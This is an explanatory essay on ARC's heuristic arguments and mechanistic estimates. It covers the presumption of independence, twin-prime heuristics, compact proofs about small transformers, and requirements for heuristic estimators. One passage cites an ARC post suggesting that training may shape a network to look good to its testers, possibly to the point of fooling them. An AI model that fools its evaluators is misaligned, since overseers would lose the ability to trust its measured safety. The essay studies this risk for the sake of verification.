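# Heuristic arguments as a standard of verification between formal proof and empirical testing

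## Proof, sampling and arguments that can be revised

A heuristic argument is reasoning that supports a best guess about a quantity and that later arguments may overturn. Number theorists and physicists have long reasoned this way, usually when they can't find a proof. Since 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to make the practice exact enough for a computer to carry out, mainly in the hope of predicting how AI systems behave on untested inputs.

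The AI systems in question are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple arithmetic. A network's behavior depends on a long list of numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on a large set of examples, and the finished list means very little to a human reader.

We start with one such network, a distribution of inputs (say, all strings of n bits, each equally likely) and a test that marks an output 1 if the network has misbehaved and 0 if it has not. The probability that the network misbehaves is the expected value of the mark, which is its average over all inputs, weighted by their probabilities. This is a definite number, but computing it directly means running the network on every input, and for n = 300 there are more inputs than atoms in the observable universe.

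### Three standards for one question

A proof that the rate lies below one in a billion would settle the matter for good. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language so explicit that a program, the proof verifier, checks every step. The verifier takes a statement and a purported proof and either accepts the proof or does not, so the reader need not trust whoever wrote it. Verifiers can check even very long proofs. Yates (2026) recounts in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that on 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI system Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. By the next day the organisations responsible for Lean had announced that it passed their checks.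 Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reckons that the proof probably contains more Lean than humans have ever written.

So neither length nor an unfamiliar author stands in the way of checking. The trouble is that someone must first find a proof, and for many ordinary questions there may be none of manageable size. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give an example. Let N be one billion and count the primes between e^N and e^N + 1000N. Roughly one in a billion integers of that size is prime, so the count should be near 1,000, and hardly anyone would doubt that it lies between 500 and 2,000. Proving even that much may require an infeasible brute-force search. (The Riemann hypothesis is no help here, since it controls only far longer stretches of integers.)

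Sampling requires much less than proof. An evaluator runs the network on m random inputs and reports the fraction that came out badly. If the true rate is p, the typical error of this estimate is √(p(1−p)/m). With a true rate of 1% and 10,000 runs, that means about 100 failures, give or take 10. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. The method works on any network without examining its weights, which is why nearly all testing of AI systems relies on it. It does badly with rare events. If the true rate is one in a million, 10,000 runs will show no failures about 99% of the time, so the test usually can't distinguish the network from one that never fails. Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, makes the general point that n random inputs reveal almost nothing about behaviour whose probability is well below 1/n.

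A heuristic argument starts from the structure of the system being analysed. In *ARC progress update*, a review of the organisation's work in 2025, ARC researcher Eric supposes that an output is catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, that each has a probability of one in a million, and that the network's structure gives reason to treat them as independent. The estimated probability of a catastrophic output is then their product, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this rate by sampling outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas a few million are enough to measure the conditions separately. But the argument doesn't provide certainty, because if the three conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

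### The presumption of independence

The risky step in that example is called the presumption of independence. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) define it as a default for combining estimates of the probabilities of A and B when nothing is known about how the two are related. The probability of both is taken to be P(A)P(B), and the estimate is revised if a relation turns up. For quantities in general, the default is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the rule in a 2012 blog post, and the paper does not present it as new. Tao also included a refinement in which events with some known correlation are treated as independent once that correlation has been taken into account. Christiano and his co-authors added the problem of formalizing the rule. They wanted a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a quantity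 and a set of arguments and returns a best guess, much as a verifier takes a statement and a proof, and they listed requirements that no known program meets.

Their main example, which they take from Tao, is estimating how many twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2) there are up to some large N. By the prime number theorem, a random integer up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, but presuming independence and multiplying the two probabilities gives 1/ln²N per integer, and so N/ln²N pairs in all. For N = 100 million, this is roughly 295,000.

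Then come the revisions. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chances. Divisibility by 3 pushes the other way, because x and x + 2 cannot both be multiples of 3, so the multiples of 3 spoil more pairs than they would if they fell independently. The same goes, more weakly, for 5, 7 and every larger prime. Each correction is a small calculation:

| Prime | Chance it divides neither number, if independent | True chance | Correction | Running product |
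|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 3/4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 3/5 | × 15/16 | 1.41 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 35/36 | 1.37 |
| all primes | | | | 1.32 |

Overall, this raises the estimate by about 30%, to 2C₂N/ln²N, where C₂ = 0.660... is the twin prime constant. For N = 100 million, that is about 389,000. Smaller numbers are prime more often than 1/ln N, so a last refinement adds up 1.32/ln²x over each x up to N, which gives about 440,400. The actual count is 440,312.

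The same method can also fail completely. For pairs (x, x + 1) that are both prime, the presumption of independence again gives N/ln²N, and hence infinitely many pairs. But one of any two neighbouring integers is even, so (2, 3) is the only such pair. The true chance in the table's row for 2 would be zero here, and that one correction reduces the whole estimate to zero.

Something similar could be true of the twin primes. Number theorists would be astonished, but nobody has ruled it out. The twin prime conjecture, that the pairs never run out, is still unproved, as is the stronger Hardy–Littlewood conjecture, which implies that the 30% correction is the last one that matters for large N. The nearest result is a proof that the statistician Weijie Su, working with an internal version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, announced in September 2026. It shows that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most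 186 apart; the previous record of 246 had stood from 2014 until that summer. Su told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the conjecture itself is still far off, because the sieve methods behind these records face a structural barrier that finer calculation will not remove. The heuristic argument gets the count right to better than one part in five thousand, although nobody has yet proved that the count keeps growing.

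The rule also applies beyond primes. Christiano and colleagues use it to estimate whether any 256-bit input to SHA-256, a standard scrambling function with a 256-bit output, produces all zeros. If the inputs to each operation inside the function are treated as independent, every output bit looks like a fair coin toss. Each input then has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of giving all zeros, so the chance that at least one of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. No experiment could test this. SHA-256 is a closer model than the primes for what ARC has in mind because, like a neural network, it is a fixed computation too large to run on every input.

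The same paper gives a rough estimate of how often the rule suffices in mathematics. Its authors sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that for more than 75% of the conjectures they could find a heuristic argument of this kind that convinced them. They rightly advise against relying on the number, because without a formal standard nobody can say how often an equally convincing argument would support something false.

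### Chance and overlooked structure

An estimate of this sort can be wrong in two ways, only one of which is reflected in the probabilities. Each x between 10,000 and 10,100 has about a 1 in 100 chance of starting a twin prime pair, so one expects about one pair in that range, or one and a half with the 30% correction. There are four, beginning at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. That is a little lucky, since four or more should turn up about 7% of the time if pairs fall independently, but it is no reason to doubt the method. Christiano and colleagues call this kind of uncertainty *chance*. It can be calculated, and it averages out over longer ranges.

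Heuristic arguments are also uncertain because they are *defeasible*, meaning that a consideration not yet noticed may change the answer. The calculated probabilities do not measure this uncertainty. For example, the argument about pairs of primes (x, x + 1) gives a probability of 1 to there being infinitely many, which is false. Correcting the error required noticing that every second number is even, and neither a larger N nor more careful arithmetic would have helped.

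This is the more serious worry for neural networks, because training gives the weights structure that nobody designed. A calculation that treats the parts of a trained network as unrelated will often be wrong, and the error won't be visible in the calculation itself. The presumption of independence is therefore a starting point, and most of the work is finding the relations that should replace it.

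### Deduction and induction

Sampling and heuristic arguments both yield guesses, but ARC thinks they differ in the kind of reasoning they use, not only in the resources they require. In Wu's terms, deductive reasoning works from the structure of an object to its other properties, while inductive reasoning generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones. Arguing from the density of primes that there are infinitely many twin primes is deductive, whereas reaching the same conclusion by counting a great many pairs would be inductive.

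Eric illustrates the difference with a small example. A network takes n-bit inputs and returns a number, and a simple heuristic argument suggests that its average output is 0. Suppose the network is run on 100 inputs and returns 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. A deductive estimator returns 100/2^n. It counts the 100 known outputs at their true value and leaves the other 2^n − 100 at the default of 0, because no argument has connected them with the ones it checked. For n = 20, this is about 0.0001. In Wu's version, the default is 1/2 and the estimate barely moves, from 1/2 to 1/2 + 50/2^n.

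This seems perverse. If the 100 inputs were a random draw, an unbroken run of 1s would be very good evidence, because a network that returned 1 on fewer than 97% of inputs would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Wu grants that inductive arguments are often more convincing than deductive ones. And if the network does return 1 on every input, the estimate of 0.0001 is far too low. ARC replies that if the network always returns 1, there ought to be a short explanation of why, and an estimator given that explanation can reach the right answer without relying on the samples. That such explanations exist is a conjecture, and without one the deductive estimate in this example is useless.

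Sampling is easier, but one reason not to rely on it alone is that it shows that a network has some property without showing what produces it. A staff member gives another reason in the 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by ARC, arguing that training has shaped the weights to look good to the people doing the testing, possibly to the point of fooling them. The staff member therefore distrusts the network but is willing to learn about the inputs from samples, because nature has not shaped its data that way.

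The post gives its own example from number theory. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the average of λ up to 2³⁰ after computing m of its values. Sampling divides the total of those values by m. The deductive estimate divides the same total by 2³⁰, because it presumes that λ averages zero and that its values are unrelated. When the post appeared, the zero average was a theorem and the independence was unproved, though the author described it as a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis has now been proved, so mathematicians know at least that totals of λ stay about as small as totals of independent coin tosses would.

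Wu points out that a sampling method stays inductive even if the m values come from a fixed formula instead of a random draw, because the method still treats the untested inputs as if they resembled the tested ones.

### What ARC wants the arguments for

The misbehaviour rate matters to ARC because of a simple plan for making AI systems safe. The plan is to build a catastrophe detector, a program that labels each output of a model as catastrophic or not, then search for inputs on which the model is likely to fail and train it until its failure rate on them is acceptably low. Even with a perfect detector, someone has to estimate that rate, and sampling is far too slow when catastrophes are rare. ARC hopes instead to record structure in a network as it forms during training and pass that record as advice to an estimator, which would predict the failure rate before the model had produced a single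 catastrophic output, so that training could lower the predicted rate.

No person would need to understand the advice, which Eric expects to be as large and unreadable as the network in some cases. Jenner's outside summary, *ARC paper* (2022), therefore places heuristic arguments somewhere between interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, and formal verification. A machine should be able to check heuristic arguments as it checks proofs, but they may be much easier to find because they do not have to provide certainty.

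ARC wrote of "heuristic arguments" in its early papers and "heuristic explanations" in later ones, and now prefers "mechanistic estimate". According to a footnote in *AlgZoo*, ARC's post about very small trained networks, the terms are essentially synonymous, except that the newest refers more naturally to the resulting number than to the reasoning behind it. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but the working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC applies this rule to every component of a network as well as to the whole.

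## What formal proof can show about a neural network, and where it stops

For small enough networks, researchers can prove a lower bound on accuracy and measure the length of the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in 102 different ways for small trained networks in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, with funding from ARC. Mechanistic interpretability means reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can follow.

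### Picking the largest of four numbers

Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with only one layer and about 8,300 weights. The team trained 151 of them from different random starting points. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ possible inputs. A computer can try every input because there are only about 17 million.

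A transformer computes an attention score for each input number and gives more weight to numbers with higher scores. In these networks, the score rises steadily with the size of the number, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number one smaller. The network then copies the heavily weighted numbers to its output. The result is nearly always the largest number, and the order of the inputs hardly affects it.

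Every proof has two parts. One is a program that reads a network's weights and returns a percentage. The other is a mathematical argument, written by hand, that for any weights whatever this percentage is no higher than the true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network completes the proof for that network, and the number of arithmetic operations in the run serves as the proof's length. (The proofs leave aside the small rounding errors of computer arithmetic.)

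| Strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy, average of 151 networks |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic: check inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic: also group small numbers and assume the worst of each group | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Quadratic attention: also bound the attention scores without multiplying out the weights | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

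The cubic proof relies on a theorem about transformers of this kind. To show that a network handles 5, 9, 2, 7 correctly, the proof only has to check simpler inputs such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here, and the program can reuse much of the arithmetic across cases. The proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

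The proof saves more computation as the input grows. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and still guarantees an accuracy of 88.4% on average. So a proof can cover a set of inputs too large to run through the network, provided someone understands how the network works.

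The researchers measured that understanding by counting the free numbers that each proof leaves unexplained and has to check one by one. Brute force leaves about 2³⁰, the cubic proof 2¹⁴, and the sub-cubic proofs 2¹² or 2¹³. Shorter proofs therefore contain more explanation. Where the researchers could not shorten a proof, as with the step that copies numbers to the output, they also could not explain well how the weights perform the computation.

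Across the 102 strategies, proofs that use more understanding of the network also tend to give looser bounds. But among proofs of a single type, the bound tends to be tighter for networks that fit the simplified description better. So a good explanation helps, but it is still a simplification, and a short proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

### Why the bounds loosen

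Suppose two parts of a network add +5 and −5 to the score of the right answer on some inputs, and −5 and +5 on the others. Their sum is always 0. A proof too short to cover the two parts together must combine the worst value of each, which gives −10, a total that never occurs. Gross and colleagues narrowed the gap between the bound and the true value by moving the average of one part into the other before taking the worst cases. That change alone raised the sub-cubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%.

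Noise in the weights was harder to deal with. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, or tables of numbers. Almost all of the product is the steady rise in score with the size of the number, and what remains after removing the main patterns looks random. In the network the team studied most closely, this remainder changes the difference between two scores by at most 1.85. That is harmless, because moving from one number to the next changes the score by about 7.

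Proving the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the matrices, which takes too much computation for a very short proof. A method that does only part of the multiplication gives a bound of 5.7. One that takes the matrices one at a time gives 97, and a cruder one based on the overall size of each matrix gives 2,732. Noise of 97 would be enough to reverse the order of two numbers 13 apart, and noise of 2,732 could reverse any two. Replacing the 5.7 method with the 97 method lowers the proven accuracy of the same network from about 67% to about 32%.

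ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a post published alongside the paper, treats this as the basic problem with proof. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. The post's example is an image-recognition network in which one neuron detects curves and passes its signal to a later curve detector. To guarantee the later neuron's behaviour, one would have to prove that no other neuron cancels the signal. Researchers who study such circuits assume that no neuron does so until somebody finds one that does.

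ARC claims more generally that a lack of structure is hard to prove. The digits of π appear to be evenly distributed, and treating them as random suggests that a tenth of them are zeros, but when ARC wrote in 2024, mathematicians regarded a proof as out of reach. Certain cryptographic hash functions seem to scramble their inputs thoroughly, but nobody knew how to prove that either. Physicists expect a gas released in one corner of a room to spread across it. Proving this in an exact model of the molecules would require ruling out the rare starting arrangements from which they gather again.

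These analogies do not show that the noise in a trained network is as intractable as the digits of π. But Gross and colleagues speculate along similar lines that there is often no short, humanly understandable reason why random errors do not build up from layer to layer, and they suggest heuristic guarantees as one possible remedy.

### Estimating the errors instead of bounding them

In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Gabriel Wu (2024) tried that remedy on a transformer that picks the largest of ten different numbers from 1 to 64. His method roughly follows the analysis behind the cubic proof, but it estimates the typical effect of an error term where the proof would assume the worst case.

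For each possible largest number, the calculation works out how the attention scores are distributed and summarises each distribution by ten averages, one for each tenth of the cases. Up to this point, the only error comes from the summarising. The calculation then uses the presumption of independence when it combines the scores, treating those of the other nine inputs as unrelated to one another, and again when it adds up the separate contributions to each output. The estimate takes about three seconds.

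For the trained network, Wu's estimate was 99.992% and the true figure was 99.990%. The proven cubic bound for networks that pick the largest of ten numbers averages 91.4%, against a true accuracy of about 99.9%. The comparison is not exact, because Wu measured the average probability that the network gives to the right answer and excluded repeated numbers, whereas Gross and colleagues counted right answers over all inputs. Even so, the proof allows a failure rate about 70 times the real one, while Wu's estimate of the shortfall from perfect accuracy was off by about a fifth.

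Wu then damaged the network 100 times by adding random noise to every weight. On the damaged networks, the estimate was too high by 2.5 percentage points on average. Overestimates matter for safety because they make a network look better than it is. A valid lower bound can't be too high, though it may be too low to be useful. The estimate also fell consistently when Wu used more than ten averages per distribution, so it depends partly on a choice unrelated to the network.

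### What defenders of proof have built since

The main argument for staying with proof is that a false explanation of a network can lower the proven bound on its accuracy but can't raise it above the true accuracy. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) sets this out as a formal requirement. Its verifier takes a network's weights and a text that explains them, and it must return a valid lower bound on accuracy whatever the text contains.

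The team applied this to 100 networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. The verifier uses the explanation to build an idealised network so symmetrical that running it once establishes its accuracy on every input. It then bounds how far the real network's outputs can be from the idealised network's. Wherever the right answer leads in the idealised network by more than that distance, the real network must also be right. This took about a third as long as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks.

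The bound was 0% for roughly half of the networks. When the researchers inspected these networks, they found that many did not work the way the explanation described, so the failed proofs had exposed a gap in understanding. An earlier published explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time. However, the researchers warn that a poor bound does not necessarily mean the explanation is wrong, because the translation from explanation to proof may have been too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations by their accuracy and simplicity.

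The networks that pick the largest number lack a component found in most language models, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates linear maps with fixed nonlinear functions. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) analyses an MLP in a network that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 59. The team found that the MLP approximates an integral by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each neuron. Checking every input showed that the approximation is off by 3% to 5%, but the best bound on this error that they could prove quickly was between 48% and 70%. Some stretches of the curve have too many rectangles and their neighbours too few, so the errors partly cancel, but the team knew no efficient way to account for this.

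All these proofs needed people to study the network first. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this work. A crosscoder is a second network, trained to describe the activity in many layers of the first as combinations of features from a single list. Turning this description into a proof requires bounding its error layer by layer. The error at each layer is at most the error from the layer before, multiplied by the largest factor by which the layer can amplify an error, plus any new error in the description. If every layer could triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049.

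The method gave meaningful bounds for individual MLP layers of a 33-million-weight language model that writes simple stories, but not for the whole model. The paper's remedy is to train the crosscoder so that one feature dominates at each neuron, which leaves fewer interactions to bound. A strong enough penalty on interactions raised the dominant feature's share from 30% to 80%, but also increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%.

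Formal proof can also give narrower guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses existing network-verification software to find small circuits inside image-recognition models that provably agree with the full model throughout a continuous region of inputs. No amount of sampling could establish agreement at every point in the region. But this guarantee does not show how often the full model misbehaves across all the inputs it might receive.

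### Whether AI-written proofs change the case

The Riemann hypothesis is partly a statement about a lack of structure, since it implies that totals of λ behave much like totals of coin tosses. The proof found with Claude therefore bears directly on ARC's argument. Mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so ARC's examples from 2024 can't settle what provers will be able to do.

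Yet a proof can be missing for two reasons. It may be hard to find, or there may be no short proof at all.

AI systems can help with the first. In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Jason Gross stressed that a compact proof is one that is quick to check, however long it took to find. People have so far done most of the searching, and they struggle with even very small networks. ARC offers its AlgZoo collection, whose networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, as a hard test of complete understanding. An AI system could study a network, propose an explanation and write the proof. Gross sees proofs as a good target for such a system because it can't score well with an explanation that merely sounds right. The length of the proof and the tightness of the bound show how much the system has understood.

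Some true claims about a network may have no short proof, and a better prover would not help with those. Suppose a network computes a hash function, and the claim is that no input produces a particular output. If the claim is true, running every input would prove it, but there may be no proof much shorter than that. More generally, if every true claim that a circuit never outputs 1 had a proof of manageable length, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and most specialists expect that they are not. This result concerns the hardest circuits, though, and claims about trained networks may be much easier to prove.

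Gross proposes changing the network. When he spoke to Filan in March 2025, he was advising projects that retrain networks to suppress useless noise. Some noise comes from parts that the network needs for other work, and there he hopes to replace arrangements that are harmless on average with systematic ones that a proof can bound with little computation. He had met no obstacle that looked fundamental, though he acknowledged that proofs about networks are very hard to get. If the plan works, the guarantees will apply to the altered networks, so developers would have to be willing to deploy those instead of the originals. It is unknown how much performance a large model would lose.

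The networks that pick the largest of four numbers would make a good test of whether the main difficulty is that short proofs are hard to find or that they don't exist. An AI system could look for a proof of 99% accuracy that takes no more than 2²¹ operations. If it found one, that would show that the 2024 bound was only 70% because such proofs are hard for people to find. Repeated failure would be some evidence that no proof that short exists.

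## What a heuristic estimator is, and why none yet meets the requirements

A proof verifier applies the same fixed rules to every step of a proof, but heuristic arguments have no such rules. Mathematicians use their own judgement to accept the argument about twin primes and reject the one about neighbouring primes. The heuristic estimator that Christiano and colleagues asked for in 2022 would replace this judgement.

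### An estimator beside a verifier

A verifier takes a statement and a text and reports whether the text proves the statement, disproves it, or does neither. A heuristic estimator takes a formal expression X that defines a number, such as the failure rate of a network on a stated set of inputs, and a set Π of arguments in a formal language. It returns a number, written G(X; Π), which is its best guess about X in light of those arguments. If X equals 1 when some statement is true and 0 when it is false, the guess is the probability that the statement is true. Unlike a verifier, which can leave a statement undecided, an estimator always gives an answer, though with no arguments that answer may be a crude default.

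Both programs have to run quickly, and neither looks for arguments. The explainer does that, and an estimate can be no more sophisticated than the arguments it uses.

An estimator takes a set of arguments because no single argument settles the question. Christiano and his co-authors illustrate this with the equation a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ in positive whole numbers. Fermat proved in the seventeenth century that it has no solutions, but the exercise is to estimate, without using his proof, the chance that a solution exists. Treating "is a sum of two fourth powers" and "is a fourth power" as independent gives 2.8%. Checking a = 6 and finding no solution lowers this to 2.3%. Any multiple of a solution is also a solution, so there are fewer separate chances of finding one, which lowers the estimate to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of two fourth powers are both more common at the lower end of the range, which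 raises it to 1.7%. Both also leave only certain remainders when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. An estimator given all four corrections should return 2.2%, regardless of their order.

### The requirements

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have.

| Requirement | What it says |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | G(c; Π) = c for any constant c |
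| Linearity | G(aX + bY; Π) = a·G(X; Π) + b·G(Y; Π) |
| Respect for proofs | For every proof that X ≥ 0 there is an argument π* such that G(X; Π) ≥ 0 whenever Π contains π* |
| Irrelevant arguments | Adding an argument with no bearing on X leaves G(X; Π) unchanged |
| Repetition and order | Repeating or rearranging the arguments leaves G(X; Π) unchanged |
| Presumption of independence | G(XY; Π) = G(X; Π)·G(Y; Π) if nothing in Π relates X to Y |

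Linearity and respect for proofs are the main requirements. Together they mean that a proof that X lies between 2 and 5 can force the estimate into that range, and a proof that X = Y can force the two estimates to agree. An estimator that meets both requirements can therefore do whatever a verifier does. The rule about constants requires only that the estimate of 2 be 2. The estimate of 2 × 2 need not be 4 until the estimator is given an argument that shows the multiplication.

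Two of the six requirements are informal because nobody has precisely defined what it means for an argument to have "no bearing" on X, or for nothing to "relate" X to Y.

No estimator can guarantee that each new valid argument will bring the estimate closer to the truth. Suppose X is the sum of three numbers, each of them +1 or −1, and the default estimate is 0. An argument then proves that the first number is +1, so the estimate rises to 1. If the other two are −1, the true total is −1, and the valid argument has doubled the error from 1 to 2. Someone who wants to mislead could therefore move the estimate away from the truth by selecting which valid arguments to present.

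A sensible-looking estimator can easily break the rules. Suppose each argument is a proof that X lies between two bounds, and the estimator returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds proved so far. Take two bits, A and B, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The product AB is either 0 or 1, so the estimator returns 1/2, although the presumption of independence suggests 1/4. It also returns 1/2 for A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B). Exactly one of these four products equals 1, so their sum is provably 1, and the estimator returns 1 for the sum. But its four separate estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity.

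Meeting all six requirements would not be enough. Christiano and colleagues would also test an estimator on informal arguments that experts already find convincing. Each argument must have a formal version that leads the estimator to the expected answer, and adding other arguments must leave that answer roughly the same. With the estimate about SHA-256, for example, it is easy to find reasons to adjust the probability by around 2⁻²⁵⁶. A reason to adjust it by 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking, so an estimator that readily moved that far would probably be accepting bad arguments. A program could pass the test by storing the answers, so the paper proposes holding some examples back.

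Existing tools fall well short of this. Number theorists often use a model proposed by Harald Cramér in 1936, which replaces the primes with a random set that contains each integer x with probability 1/ln x. The model applies to only one subject and omits the 30% correction for twin primes. Allowing arguments to add any proven fact about the primes to the model would supply the correction, but would also make it possible to argue for any conclusion. A logical inductor, an algorithm from 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements of every kind by giving more weight to methods that have predicted well so far. It might learn to give weight to arguments like the one for twin primes, but it would not assess them on their merits.

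### Carrying averages and correlations through a calculation

The estimators that ARC could write down work on circuits, which are calculations broken into elementary steps. The simplest, mean propagation, goes through the steps in order and estimates the average of each result, applying the presumption of independence every time.

Mean propagation gives the wrong average for the circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃), whose three inputs are random bits. AND is multiplication when the bits are 0 and 1. Each input averages 1/2, so each inner AND averages 1/4, and mean propagation gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the output. The correct average is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three inputs are 1. Mean propagation treats the two inner gates as independent, but both depend on x₂.

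The error can be larger. In a circuit from Christiano and colleagues, two gates share an input, each gate is 1 with probability 3/8, and the output is 1 when the gates differ. Mean propagation estimates the probability that the output is 1 as 30/64, or about 47%, but the true probability is 25%.

*Covariance propagation* repairs the first example completely. The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], which is precisely the error that the presumption of independence makes about their product. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. The method keeps a running estimate of covariances as well as averages, and updates them by these rules:

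- For a sum, averages add, and Cov(X + Y, Z) = Cov(X, Z) + Cov(Y, Z).
- For a product, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y).
- The covariance of a product with a third quantity is estimated as Cov(XY, Z) ≈ E[X]Cov(Y, Z) + E[Y]Cov(X, Z).

Only the last rule is a guess. It is exact when X, Y and Z jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to several variables. This is the maximum-entropy distribution for given averages and covariances, which means roughly that using it adds no assumptions beyond those values.

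In the example, x₂ has variance 1/4. Its covariance with the second inner gate, x₂x₃, is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The covariance between the two inner gates is 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. Adding this to the earlier estimate gives 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is correct.

A circuit with a million steps has about 500 billion pairs to follow, and most of them may not matter. The estimator therefore takes advice π, a list of pairs, computes the covariances of those pairs, and sets all others to 0. Three entries are enough for the small circuit: x₂ with itself, x₂ with the second inner gate, and the two inner gates with each other. If any of the three is missing, the estimate falls back to 1/16. Combining advice from several people is simple, since the estimator pools their lists.

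Pairs do not capture everything, however. Let X and Y be independent coin tosses, each +1 or −1, and let Z = XY. Every average is 0 and so is every covariance between two different variables, yet the product XYZ is always 1. What the pairs leave out is the third *cumulant*:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

Here it equals 1. Cumulants are defined for groups of variables of every size. The cumulant of one variable is its average, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. To get the average of a product of variables, one takes every way of dividing them into groups, multiplies the cumulants of the groups in each division, and adds up the results. Each cumulant thus measures the part of the relation among its variables that smaller groups don't explain.

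*Cumulant propagation* extends the method to these larger groups. The advice lists the groups to follow. The estimator works through the circuit step by step, computing each listed cumulant from the newest step's definition and the cumulants it already has. It treats every unlisted cumulant as 0. This generalizes the presumption of independence by assuming that a group of variables has no relation of its own unless the advice lists it. ARC has since used the method on random neural networks, where it competes with sampling.

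### Averages of squares that come out negative

According to Christiano and colleagues, cumulant propagation has every property on the list except respect for proofs. The failure is easy to produce. Let X, Y and Z have average 0 and variance 1, and suppose the advice covers the pairs X, Y and Y, Z, which both have a covariance of 0.9. It does not cover X and Z. Multiplying out the square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

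The estimator sets the unknown covariance to 0 and returns −1.2 for the average of a square, which can't be negative. No three quantities could have the covariances the estimator assumes, because if X and Z are both so closely tied to Y, their covariance with each other must be at least 0.62.

Maximum entropy suggests a better default, Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y)Cov(Y, Z)/Var(Y), which here is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The estimate then becomes +0.42. The gap between the two estimates widens as the chain gets longer. With five variables, each with a covariance of 0.9 with its neighbours, the estimated variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is −2.2 if the other covariances are set to 0 and about +1 under maximum entropy. With a hundred variables, setting the other covariances to 0 gives −78.

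For covariances alone, one can avoid the problem by tracking every pair, which takes an amount of computation that grows with the square of the circuit's size. For higher cumulants, the authors know of no remedy that avoids an exponential slowdown. Maximum entropy may not give an answer either, because a maximum-entropy distribution may not exist. Suppose X has average 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are 0, and the advice omits the sixth. Setting the sixth to 0 makes the estimated average of (100X − X³)² fall below −8,000, which is impossible for a square. But no distribution with the given cumulants has maximum entropy. Making X almost normal, with ever rarer and larger outliers, brings the entropy closer to its upper limit without reaching it, and the sixth cumulant grows without bound.

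Replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0 would make the estimate consistent with the proof, but an average square of 0 means that X − 2Y + Z is always 0, a very strong claim that nothing in the advice supports. In a sum with many terms, it amounts to assuming that the uncomputed terms exactly cancel the computed ones. The replacement also breaks linearity, because the estimates for X², XY and the other pieces still add up to −1.2 while the estimate for the whole is now 0.

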